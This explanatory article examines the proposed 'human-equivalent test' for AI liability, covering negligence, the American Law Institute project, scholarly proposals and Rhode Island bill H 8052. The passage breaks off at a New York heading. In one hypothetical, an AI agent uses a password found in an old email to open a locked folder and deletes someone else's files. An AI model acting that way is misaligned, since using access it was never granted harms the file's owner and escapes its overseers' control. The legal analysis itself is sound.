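# The Human-Equivalent Test for AI Liability: Judging an AI's Conduct as if an Employee Had Done It

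## How the law assigns responsibility for harm

The human-equivalent test is a proposed rule that would make a company liable for harm caused by an AI system if the same conduct by a human would create liability. Suppose a customer in a camping shop asks an employee whether a charcoal grill will keep a tent warm overnight. The employee says yes, and the customer lights one and is poisoned by carbon monoxide in his sleep. A week later, a second customer asks the chatbot on the shop's website the same question, gets the same answer and suffers the same injury. The law has an established way to hold the shop liable for the first injury, but it is much less clear how it would do so for the second.

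### Negligence

Both customers would look to tort law, under which courts can order compensation for what the British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law reform body, calls "non-contractual civil wrongs causing harm to people and property". In the United States and England, judges made most of tort law case by case, and lawyers call such judge-made rules common law. These rules apply to a new technology before any legislature has acted, which is why Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects tort law to govern most of advanced AI development until stronger regulation arrives. He describes negligence as the most general and flexible common law claim.

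A person is negligent when they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and cause them harm as a result. A claimant has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is usually easy to prove in cases of physical injury, since people generally owe reasonable care to those whom their actions put at risk. The assistant who advises a customer about fire and ventilation owes that customer reasonable care in giving the advice. Courts are much less willing to find a duty when the only loss is financial.

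Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires in the circumstances. For an ordinary adult, courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and for a doctor or an engineer they look to competent members of the profession. An assistant who sincerely believed the advice and tried hard still breaches the duty if a reasonable assistant would have known better. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the underlying trade-off as a formula. A person is careless if they omit a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If bad advice about grills carries a one in 10,000 chance of a $5 million injury, the expected loss is $500 each time, while reading the warning on the bag of charcoal takes a minute. Juries seldom do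 this arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors.

The harm must also be of a kind that the defendant could foresee. Even the company that built an AI model often cannot predict a particular answer. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, thinks this is a smaller obstacle to liability than it appears. In a 2026 podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, he argued that a company needs to foresee only the general pattern of risk. If it trains a diagnostic model solely on data from white men, it can foresee that the model will perform badly on other patients, even if it cannot predict the specific errors.

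To prove causation, the claimant must show both that the injury would not have happened without the careless act and that it resulted from the risk that made the act careless. A camper who trips over the grill on the way to the tent has no claim based on the advice about heating. Geistfeld expects causation to produce some of the hardest disputes about AI, because the models work by probabilities. He compares these disputes to drug cases, where the only available evidence may be that 3 percent of those who took a medicine fell ill. He reasons that if no victim could ever prove causation, the developer's duty of care would have no practical effect, but that a court cannot simply excuse claimants from proving their case.

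Finally, damage means actual harm. If the customer wakes up cold and opens the tent in time, the assistant was just as careless, but there is no harm to compensate. In most American states, a customer who ignored a printed warning would receive less compensation, because courts reduce the award by the victim's share of the fault.

### Intentional torts and strict liability

Some torts require intent, not just carelessness. Familiar examples are battery (harmful or offensive contact), assault (making someone fear such contact) and false imprisonment. In 2026 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published a new volume on these torts. According to its newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), the volume also covers a newly named tort, "purposeful infliction of bodily harm". An assistant who recommends the grill in order to poison the customer would commit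 this tort. Intent usually means that a person acted in order to bring about a result, or knew that it was substantially certain to follow. Proof of intent supports some claims that negligence does not. For example, an offensive touch is a battery even if it leaves no injury. Courts are also more willing to add punitive damages when intent is proved, to punish the wrongdoer in addition to the damages that compensate the victim. But requiring intent makes the outcome depend on a state of mind, which is hard to identify in a chatbot.

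Strict liability, by contrast, does not depend on fault. A demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbor's wall must pay even if it took every precaution, and the keeper of an escaped tiger must likewise pay for the harm it does. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that applying this standard to AI would shift risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from the technology. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, at least for general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people other than the company. Presumably the worry is that a company that pays for all the harm its model does, while others enjoy much of the good, has reason to hold back a model that would leave society better off. He acknowledges that most legal scholars who have written about AI liability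 disagree with him.

In everyday commerce, strict liability matters most in product law. A seller may be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, whereas someone who provides a service, such as a plumber or a financial adviser, is ordinarily liable only for carelessness. According to Geistfeld, the rules differ because manufacturers build their safety decisions into the product, so a court can examine the product without examining the manufacturer's conduct. When the case involves a service, the court has only the provider's conduct to examine. A chatbot produces information, and courts are still working out which rules should govern it.

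### Vicarious and direct liability

The law often makes one person pay for a wrong that someone else committed. This is called vicarious liability. Suppose a delivery company hires a driver with a clean record, trains her properly and keeps the van in good repair. While making deliveries, she glances at her phone and hits a cyclist. The company must pay even though it did nothing wrong. The rule that makes employers liable in this way, *respondeat superior*, applies when an employee commits a tort within the scope of employment, meaning the range of acts for which the employer must answer.

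A second delivery company hires a driver knowing that he has twice lost his license for drunk driving. He drinks at lunch and hits another cyclist. This company too may be vicariously liable for its driver, but it is also directly liable for its own wrong, because a reasonable company would not have let him drive.

The two claims require different evidence. The cyclist suing the first company has to prove only what the driver did and that she was at work when she did it. To sue the second company directly, the cyclist must prove what its managers knew, what a careful employer would have done with that knowledge, and that the bad decision led to the crash. That evidence is in the company's files, and obtaining it takes time and money, so a victim will usually prefer a vicarious claim when one is available. The driver is personally liable in both cases, though few drivers could pay for a serious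 injury.

The first camping customer has this easier route. If he proves that the assistant was careless at work, the shop has to pay, however well it trained its staff. The second customer has no careless employee to point to. He can still bring a direct claim, for example that the shop put the chatbot on its website without testing it on questions about fire, or that the company that built it designed it carelessly. But he then has to show what the company he is suing did wrong.

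### The parties to an AI harm

Several such companies may be involved. The developer trains the underlying model. A software firm that buys access to the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on specialized material, such as product manuals and old customer conversations) is also a developer. The camping shop is the deployer, the company that puts the system into use. The customer is the user. A friend asleep in the same tent, who never spoke to the chatbot or accepted its terms of service, is an injured outsider. One company can have more than one of these roles, as when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public.

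Geistfeld describes the AI supply chain as a stack of layers and would base each company's duties on what it can control from its own layer. Only the original developer can choose the base model's training data, so the developer has to be responsible for that choice. A firm that fine-tunes the model is responsible for the data it adds. Companies nearer the customer often have to monitor for dangerous use, since a developer that only supplies the model may never see the conversations. A model bill for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would instead authorize joint and several liability across the whole chain. A victim could then collect the full sum from any one of the liable companies, which would have to settle the shares among themselves.

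The AI system is missing from this list of parties because it is not a legal person. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies qualify, so if the camping shop is a company, it can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit. An AI system can do none of this. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the group's draft on AI harms, which was open for comment until February 2026, starts from the premise that AI is not a legal person. American law likewise treats AI systems as things. Some scholars and lawmakers have suggested a special legal status for robots, but without one a chatbot owes nobody a duty of care, and nobody can sue it.

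The second customer's case runs into trouble here. When an employee causes harm, a court first finds that the employee broke a duty, then holds the employer liable. When a chatbot causes the harm, there is no employee who broke a duty, so vicarious liability has nothing to pass on. The human-equivalent test tries to fill this gap by imagining that a person gave the chatbot's answer. If that person would have been liable, a company must pay as though the person had existed. Which company in the stack should pay is a separate question.

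### The American Law Institute's project

American courts facing such questions often turn to the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law. A Restatement sets out rules in numbered sections, with explanations and examples, and describes the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it. A section becomes binding only when a court adopts it, as the Supreme Court of New Jersey did in 2026 with a section on when a lawyer owes a duty of care to someone who is not a client. A single section can be very influential. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the section that launched strict products liability in the United States took up about 14 pages, and that the case law it generated later filled a volume of more than 300.

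The American Law Institute's Council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. There is too little case law on AI to restate, so the Institute chose its Principles format, which looks like a Restatement but reasons from existing doctrine to cases that courts have not yet decided. Two scholars, Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, write the drafts as the project's reporters. Their advisers include judges, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

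Geistfeld comes close to the human-equivalent test for AI agents that deal with people online, as in financial transactions. He finds it plausible to require such agents to behave as a reasonable person would, because they replace human labor and the people they deal with need to know what to expect. A court could then judge an agent by its behavior, much as it judges a person without examining the person's thoughts. He offers this only as a first approximation. He expects other cases to depend on a model's inner workings, and thinks some may need targeted strict liability rules.

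The project is narrower than its title suggests. According to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, it covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects. It therefore covers the poisoned camper, but not a customer whom a chatbot persuades to make a ruinous investment or a person whom it falsely describes as having committed a crime. The reporters have also postponed user liability to a second round.

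The American Law Institute's AI project is at an early stage. The reporters revised their first attempt to separate products from services after it met what Geistfeld called a lukewarm reception. Preliminary Draft No. 2, which participants discussed on June 26, 2026, contained the first five sections of an opening chapter on AI models and systems and three sections on products and services, but no rules on what makes a product defective. The Institute scheduled another project meeting for October 30. Only its members and project participants can read the drafts. The Council and then the members must approve each part. The members vote at an annual meeting and did not vote on the AI project in May 2026, so the earliest they could approve any of it is May 2027. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take about a decade, but he expects courts to cite the drafts well before then.

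## What the test asks and the argument for it

The human-equivalent test replaces a question about a machine with a question about a person, because courts have long practice in judging people. A court applying it would describe what the AI system did, imagine a human doing the same thing in the same position, ask whether that human would be liable and, if so, order a company to pay.

The court judges the camping shop's chatbot by imagining a human shop assistant who is asked the same question about the grill and has the same product information. A reasonable assistant would have known of the danger or read the bag, so an assistant who gave the chatbot's advice would have been negligent, and the company owes the customer compensation if he proves that the advice caused his injury. As in a vicarious liability claim, he does not need the company's internal files.

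### Who has proposed it

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, set out an early version of the test using three accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passerby, so the operator is negligent. In the second, a crane tips over while its operator is using it properly, and the manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. In the third, a computer runs the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Abbott argues that current law treats the third accident like the second, although the computer has made the same mistake as the operator in the first. He would judge the computer's act as a court judges the operator's, and make the supplier pay if the act was careless. Strict liability would continue to apply unless the supplier first proved that its system is safer on average than a person.

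A year later, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommended a similar rule in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Under the proposal, a company that uses autonomous technology as it would use a human helper would bear the same liability as it would for the helper. The group meant this rule to supplement others, including strict liability for machines that pose serious risks in public places.

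Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has proposed one version of the test for cars and another for chatbots. In *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (Brookings, 2025), he followed the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman in arguing that a carmaker should pay when its system fails to avoid an accident that a reasonable human driver would have avoided. After Reuters reported that an internal Meta policy had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, MacCarthy extended the idea to speech. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025), he argued that a company should be liable if its chatbot gives "advice, guidance, or recommendations that would create liability if provided by a human". Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make versions of the test law.

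The most recent of these proposals followed a German case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reported that a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, because it regarded the summaries as Google's own words. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the ruling and drew from it the general rule that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They pointed out that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, and that a company whose human agent signed a contract in its name would have to honor it.

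### Four choices

The proposals differ on four questions that anyone applying the test has to answer: which human the court should compare the AI to (the comparator), whether to compare conduct or outcomes, which company pays, and which of the human's defenses also apply.

| Version | Comparator | What the court compares | Who pays | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Reasonable person | The act, not the design | Manufacturer and others in the supply chain | Reasonable conduct, if the system is safer on average than a person |
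| Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies | Human helper, until machines do better | Performance | Operator of the technology | Those in each country's rules on liability for helpers |
| Brookings, on cars | Competent, attentive and unimpaired driver | Whether that driver would have avoided the accident | Car manufacturer | Reasonable driving |
| MacCarthy, on chatbots | Human adviser or licensed professional | The advice | Company that provides the chatbot | Free speech, but not a disclaimer alone |
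| Schneier and Sanders | Human writer, doctor or other agent | Statements and contracts | Whoever deploys the system | None discussed |

The outcome of a case can depend on which human the AI is compared with. An ordinary adult may not know that a dying charcoal fire is dangerous in a tent, but someone who sells grills should. For self-driving cars, Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes several possible comparisons, including the average driver, a standard that counts drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also measures its cars against an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired. Koopman prefers a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the circumstances.

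Licensed work raises a further difficulty because MacCarthy compares chatbots to both unlicensed people and licensed professionals. He argues that a company whose chatbot answers medical or legal questions directly is practicing without a license, but he also suggests that it should pay for any answer that would be malpractice if a doctor or lawyer had given it. An unlicensed person may break the law merely by giving medical advice, however good it is, while a licensed doctor is liable only for bad advice that causes harm. Since chatbots generally hold no license, comparing them to unlicensed people could keep them out of whole professions. If they were compared to doctors instead, they could give advice, and courts would judge their answers one at a time.

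The choice between conduct and outcome matters most when a machine perceives the world differently from a person. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van. A self-driving car brakes the instant its sensors register her, but they register her a second late and the car hits her. The car did nothing wrong if the court asks only whether it braked promptly on detecting her, but the manufacturer is liable if the court asks whether an attentive driver would have avoided the collision. Abbott compares acts, but he would probably also hold the manufacturer liable, because he thinks it irrelevant what a computer was "thinking". On his approach, the late detection is no excuse, just as a driver cannot escape liability by explaining that she was slow to notice the child. The difficulty is smaller when an AI gives advice, because the words are both the conduct and the cause of the harm.

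It is easy to say which company pays in the case of Meta AI, because Meta develops the model, runs the chatbot and offers it to the public. It is harder in the case of the camping shop. Schneier and Sanders would hold the shop responsible as the deployer. Abbott would begin with the software firm and the developer, using the rules that already divide product liability among manufacturers, component makers and retailers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would hold the operator liable, meaning whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it. The group recognized that there may be two operators, a business that decides to use a system and a supplier that keeps updating and supporting it.

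MacCarthy would let the company use any free-speech defense that a human speaker would have. If the law protects a columnist who recommends a foolish diet, it would also protect a company whose chatbot recommends the same diet. He is less willing to accept disclaimers. He imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them. Nobody would think this notice freed the carmaker from liability, and he argues that an AI company can likewise foresee that people will act on a chatbot's answers despite the small print.

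Some defenses depend on human frailty. In American and English law, a driver who crashes because of a sudden illness he had no reason to expect is usually not negligent. An unforeseeable software fault looks like the machine's equivalent. Yet the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would make a hospital pay when its surgical robot malfunctions unforeseeably, even if the hospital had taken every precaution. The two cases may differ because a company can price, insure and eventually repair a software fault more easily than it can prevent an employee's heart attack. But that is a reason to treat machines more strictly than people, so the human comparison alone does not support the Expert Group's result.

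### The argument from substitution

The main argument for the test concerns what happens when a company replaces a person with a machine. It has three premises:

1. The victim suffers the same injury whether a person or a machine caused it.
2. The company chose the machine and profits from the choice.
3. If machines carried less liability than people, companies would have a reason to replace people even where the machines were more dangerous.

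On this argument, a company should answer for a machine as it would have answered for a person doing the same work. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies based its rule on equal treatment of victims, who should not receive less compensation merely because a company used a machine where it could have used a person. Schneier and Sanders put more weight on incentives. They argue that if faulty AI were an excuse, anyone hiring would have little reason to choose human writers, lawyers or doctors, who cost more and bring liability with them.

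In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), Abbott turned a related idea into a general principle he calls AI legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior. He argues that people benefit when humans and machines compete on merit, and that the law often favors one side. He does not think that machines themselves deserve fair treatment. Tax law favors machines, because a business that replaces an employee with a chatbot stops paying tax on her wages, and may save money even if the chatbot costs slightly more before tax. He argues that tort law favors people, because strict liability for defective products makes machines more expensive to use.

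Abbott wants similar treatment for humans and machines, as do Schneier and Sanders, but they fear opposite mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant costs a shop $50,000 a year and her careless answers cause $10,000 of harm, while a chatbot costs $45,000 and causes $30,000 of harm. With the harm included, the assistant costs $60,000 and the chatbot $75,000, so a shop that pays for both kinds of harm keeps the assistant. A shop that pays only for her mistakes compares $60,000 with $45,000 and replaces her, leaving its customers to bear the $30,000 of harm the chatbot causes.

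A hypothetical taxi company illustrates Abbott's worry. Its driver costs $50,000 a year and causes $20,000 of harm, half of it through carelessness. The company is liable only for the careless half, so it pays $60,000 in total. A self-driving system costs $52,000 and causes $10,000 of harm. If strict liability adds all of that harm to the price, the system costs $62,000 and the company keeps the driver, even though switching would halve the injuries. If the system's supplier had to pay only for the half that would count as careless in a person, the system would cost $57,000 and the company would switch.

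Whether equal treatment would raise or lower a company's liability therefore depends on how strict the existing law is. Abbott considers product liability the stricter regime. MacCarthy, writing for Brookings, argues that it can be hard to use in practice, because a claimant often has to show that the manufacturer missed an affordable design that would have prevented the accident, while the manufacturer holds most of the relevant knowledge. He would therefore keep claims for defective products and add the human comparison as another route to compensation. Abbott would replace strict liability with the comparison for machines that are safer than people, which would leave some victims who could now recover with nothing.

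### Whether the premises hold

Not everyone accepts that an injury by a machine is the same wrong as an injury by a person. An article from the University of Southern California's Gould School of Law quotes the scholar Keating's remark that people do not share "membership in a moral community" with self-driving cars. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, similarly argues that people owe one another a kind of care that a machine cannot give, and that handing such work to a machine is a failure of care even when the decision was reasonable. It concludes that the company should pay for any resulting harm without proof of fault. On this view, the human-equivalent test gives victims too little because it creates no liability when a machine behaves as well as a reasonable person would.

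This seems more persuasive for a nurse than for a crane operator. A patient may value a nurse's attention for its own sake, but a passerby mainly wants the steel frame not to fall. And if companies had to pay for accidents caused by machines that acted reasonably, but not for accidents caused by employees who did, they would have a reason to keep using people even where people injure more passersby.

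Liability requires more than an identical injury. A camper who lights a grill in his tent on his own initiative becomes just as ill, and nobody owes him compensation. The argument also needs a reason to hold the company liable, and the company's choice to use a machine is meant to provide one.

But a company that deploys AI has not always replaced anyone. A person who asks a free chatbot about a rash at night would otherwise have asked a search engine, or nobody. Abbott argues that the machine need not replace an actual worker, as long as it does a task a person could reasonably do. The test would therefore cover a new taxi company that has only ever used driverless cars. This makes the comparison with an employee possible, but it weakens the claim that the company has escaped a liability it would otherwise have had. The company's choice to offer the service may still be reason enough to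 hold it responsible.

Even if a chatbot's conduct is judged as an employee's would be, the company using it also need not be liable in the same way as an employer. If the camping shop hires an outside fire-safety consultant who gives a customer careless advice, the consultant's firm is normally liable and the shop often is not. A chatbot that the shop rents from a software firm resembles this consultant at least as much as an employee. The shop can supervise an assistant and correct her mistakes, but it may be unable to retrain a rented model. The software firm can retrain the model, but it did not save the assistant's wages.

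Abbott replies that companies can redistribute the cost by contract. For instance, a carmaker might promise to cover its software suppliers' liability in return for a cheaper license. This works well among large companies, but a small shop that has to accept a developer's standard terms may end up paying for defects it couldn't find or fix.

The claim about incentives is sound in principle, but Schneier and Sanders do not estimate how large the effect is. Wages and taxes probably matter more than liability in most decisions to automate, at least where serious injuries are rare. Unclear liability may even put customers off. The Open University's *'Sue me, please'* describes an "accountability dividend" for human workers: a customer whose roofer drops a tile on a car knows whom to sue, while a claim over an AI roofer could take months to trace through the supply chain. Schneier and Sanders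 similarly think nobody will trust AI agents to make purchases for them unless someone takes responsibility for the agents' mistakes. Customers can exert this pressure only if they know they are dealing with a machine and can go elsewhere, and the owner of a car parked below the roof has no say in who or what does the work.

### Whether humans are a good baseline

Services performed by people also do a great deal of harm, so matching them may be too modest a goal. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* reports more than 40,000 deaths and roughly 2.4 million injuries from human driving in the United States in 2023. MacCarthy, writing for Brookings, presents similar figures more favorably, as about one fatal accident in every 100 million miles. He wants the human standard as a minimum, but concedes that it gives carmakers no powerful incentive to do better. He wants regulators to set stricter targets,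 such as a reaction time faster than any human's.

Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person, not an average one. The reasonable driver is sober and watches the road, and many real drivers fall short of that. But even a reasonable driver needs time to react, so the human comparison may excuse a manufacturer from liability for an accident that better engineering would have prevented by making the machine stop sooner.

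A machine may also be safer than people overall and still make mistakes that no reasonable person would make. According to Changing Lanes, Waymo reports 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks in the same cities, over more than 220 million driverless miles. A court applying the test would not consider the crashes Waymo prevented when judging one that a careful driver would have avoided. The law treats people the same way. A surgeon who has saved 100 patients must still compensate the next one if she injures him carelessly. The safer company still has an advantage, because it has fewer injuries to pay for.

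Abbott makes a similar point with a self-driving car that is better than people at avoiding collisions in general but worse at avoiding white cars. He would judge it by the negligence standard even after it hits a white car, because it still reduces collisions overall. The manufacturer would still be liable if a reasonable driver would have avoided the white car, which would give it a reason to fix the fault.

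This incentive may cause some services to close. Schneier and Sanders expect that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors profitably if they are liable for what these systems tell people, and they accept that outcome. They cite tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of Google's AI summaries and, from more than five trillion searches a year, calculate 16,000 erroneous summaries every second. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, and they acknowledge that most of the errors are harmless. It also doesn't show that people would do better, since no company could employ enough writers to summarize every search. The public would lose little if an unreliable summary disappeared, but it could lose much more if the same rule closed a medical service that makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. Such a service could close because it reaches far more patients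 than doctors do, so the total claims could exceed what patients are willing to pay for it.

Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, rejects equal treatment as a starting point. She argues that Abbott's neutrality depends on a false equivalence between humans and robots, and that lawmakers should begin with what a rule is meant to achieve. Abbott had allowed for this objection by offering neutrality only as a default from which the law may depart for good reason, and by saying that it should not weaken accountability. Abbott (2020), in *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, defends the principle even if AI never becomes better than people at most things, and opposes holding AI back merely to protect human jobs.

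So they disagree largely about who must justify a special rule for machines. The disagreement matters little in the poisoned camper's case, because compensating him would both serve the purposes of tort law and treat the chatbot like a human assistant. It matters more when a self-driving car that is safer than most drivers hits someone in an accident no human could have avoided. Equal treatment would leave that victim without compensation, while a lawmaker who began with the purpose of compensating injured people might well make the manufacturer pay.

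## Bills that would write the test into law

Rhode Island's H 8052, which Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced in February 2026, would write nearly the whole human-equivalent test into law. A New York bill would apply a narrower version to work that requires a license. California has already enacted a law on AI and liability, but it only removes one possible defense.

### Rhode Island's liability rule

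The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers liable for injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when two conditions hold. First, an AI system must have caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done the same. Second, neither the user nor any company that modified the system may have intended that conduct or caused it by negligence.

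Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to tidy the files on its server. The server also holds backups belonging to an architect who rents a room from the firm. Her name is on the folder, but the agent mistakes its contents for clutter and deletes them. A week later her laptop fails, and redrawing the lost plans costs her $40,000.

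Under H 8052, a court would compare the agent with an office temp given the same instruction. A careful temp would have seen the name on the folder and asked before deleting it, so the agent's conduct would count as negligence. The developer would then owe the architect compensation even if it had trained and tested the agent well. The architect might still have to argue about what kind of loss she suffered, because the bill covers "all injuries" without defining them. A court would have to decide whether deleted files are property damage or pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property.

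The word "crime" makes H 8052 slightly broader than the test. Some criminal statutes give victims no right to sue the person who broke the law. Under the bill, a developer could owe compensation for conduct that would expose a human only to prosecution.

The architect's claim also depends on what the accounting firm did. If its manager had told the agent to delete every folder that nobody had opened for a year, knowing that the architect's was among them, the deletion would result from the manager's negligence. The developer would owe nothing under the bill, and the architect would have to sue the firm. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can divide the blame, for example 20 percent to the manager and 80 percent to the developer. H 8052 does not allow this division, so a small mistake by the manager could end the claim against the developer.

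The rule is odder still for a software firm that fine-tuned the agent, because H 8052 counts such a firm as both a developer and an intermediary. If the firm was careful, it is strictly liable as a developer. If it was careless, the condition about intermediaries is not met, and the architect has to prove negligence in the ordinary way. This makes a careless firm harder to sue than a careful one, which the sponsors are unlikely to have intended.

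Some torts and crimes also require a state of mind. Suppose the architect had locked her folder, and the agent found the manager's password in an old email, used it and deleted the files. If a person had done this, whether it was a computer crime might depend on their knowing they had no permission. Under H 8052, the jury would first decide whether a person who acted as the agent did, in similar circumstances, would have known that. If so, the jury would presume that the agent knew, and the developer would have to persuade it otherwise. The developer might produce logs showing that a software fault had kept the warning on the locked folder from reaching the model, but it could not argue that machines cannot know anything. A court could therefore decide the case without choosing among scholars' theories of machine intent.

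The bill covers every tort except defamation, so if a chatbot falsely accused someone of a crime, that person would have to rely on existing law.

### How the defenses changed

Carson had introduced an earlier version, H 5224, in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored its Senate counterpart, S 358. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) covered fewer systems and victims, but its defenses did less to limit the claims of the victims it covered.

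| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | People other than the user | Anyone injured |
| When the user or an intermediary releases the developer | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
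| Effect of the defenses | Defeat strict liability under the bill | Defeat all liability, including under existing law |

The change in the third row makes developers liable more often. Anyone who uses AI agents can anticipate that one will occasionally delete the wrong file, but using them is not necessarily careless. The accounting firm's general awareness of the risk might have released the developer from liability under H 5224, but it would not under H 8052.

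Both versions give the developer two defenses. One applies if the system met the standard of care for "humans who perform the same function". The other applies to a "capabilities failure", in which the system does its job worse than the user expected but does nothing that would be a tort or crime if a person did it.

The human-standard defense can make a difference when a task requires skill, because the liability rule refers to an adult of sound mind and the defense refers to people who perform the same function. An ordinary adult would be careless merely to try prescribing a heart drug, but a doctor who prescribed it might have treated the patient well, and the developer could rely on the doctor's standard. The defense adds little in the architect's case. Once she has proved that a careful temp would not have deleted her files, the developer can hardly prove that the agent was as careful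 as a temp should be.

The defense also matters when a person would be liable for an honest mistake, because it then narrows the human-equivalent test. Someone who deliberately destroys another person's property can be liable for conversion, an intentional tort, even if they reasonably believed the property was their own. Suppose the architect had saved her backups in a folder with the accounting firm's name on it. A temp who deleted the folder would not be negligent but might be liable for conversion, whereas the agent's developer could avoid liability by proving that the agent had taken reasonable care.

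A capabilities failure might occur if the agent missed half of the clutter, so that the server filled up and the architect's next backup did not fit. A temp who did only part of the job probably would not owe her anything, and neither would the developer. The defense adds nothing to the bill's liability rule, because that rule already excludes conduct that would be lawful if a person did it.

Both defenses have much more effect on other claims. Under H 5224, a victim who lost because of them could still sue for negligence or over a defective product. H 8052 makes them absolute defenses that also defeat liability "under the common law or existing statutes". For example, a developer might advertise a system that finds tumors radiologists miss, and the system might overlook one that no radiologist would have seen. Under current law, the patient might be able to show that an inexpensive design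 change would have caught it. Under H 8052, the developer would have a complete defense because a competent radiologist would also have missed the tumor. Read literally, the human-standard defense even covers defamation claims, although the liability rule does not.

It is unclear which developers could use these defenses. They protect the developer of a "covered model", a term H 8052 does not define. The term is probably left over from the earlier bill, H 5224, which defined it by computing power and cost. A court might extend it to every AI system, but until one did, the developer of a small model could not be sure of having either defense.

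### The arguments in Rhode Island

The Rhode Island General Assembly's announcement, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), named the sponsors but no drafter. It quoted Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, who called the bill balanced and "innovation-friendly". The bill's definition of a covered model closely follows the one in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Gu said the Rhode Island bill was about accidents, in which a system does something harmful "that the user never intended". The sponsors argued that victims of such accidents usually have no claim against the user and would struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

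Technology companies objected mainly to strict liability. The trade group TechNet argued in *HB 8052* (2026), a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, that liability regardless of care would remove the incentive to invest in safety. This seems wrong in general. If $1 million of testing would prevent $3 million of claims, a developer that has to pay those claims would save $2 million by testing. It would lose only the chance to avoid paying by proving that it was careful. The liability is also less strict than TechNet suggests, because a developer would owe nothing when its system behaved as well as a careful person.

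The objection about control is stronger. The Rhode Island Business Coalition's *H.8052, An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) argued that the original developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model, and that each company should be responsible for the step it controls. TechNet added that a developer who releases a model openly could be liable for a stranger's use of it. H 8052 would release the developer if the stranger was careless, but not if the model did harm despite the stranger's reasonable care. The developer would then pay for a use it never knew about, but it made the model, and the injured person had even less control. The case for making the developer pay is weaker when the developer is a student who fine-tunes a small model and gives it away. H 8052 would cover that student because it dropped the thresholds on computing power and cost. The coalition seems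 to have been responding partly to the older version, since its letter describes a bill limited to "certain" models and to harm suffered by non-users.

TechNet also complained that the presumption about mental states treats software as if it were human. A court could apply the presumption without believing that an agent has intentions, but TechNet is right that intentional torts would become easier to prove. H 8052 leaves open whether a presumed intention could support punitive damages against a developer that had done nothing wrong itself.

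According to TechNet, no human standard of care covers everything a general-purpose model can do. A court would not need one, because the bill refers only to the function the system was performing when it caused the injury. For the accounting firm's agent, that function is tidying files. TechNet also wrote that tracing an injury to a particular development decision is exceptionally difficult, but this favors the bill. A victim who has to prove negligent design faces that difficulty, while under H 8052 the architect would only have to connect her loss to what the agent did.

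A Rhode Island resident who wrote to the committee supporting the bill relied on the argument from substitution, and thought it would be good if liability led some vendors to keep very dangerous products off the market. He also wrote that victims currently cannot sue AI vendors at all, but they can already sue for negligence or over a defective product if they can find the evidence.

The 2025 bills did not become law. The House Judiciary Committee heard H 8052 in March 2026 and appears to have taken no further action. A new legislature takes office in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

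### New York and unlicensed practice

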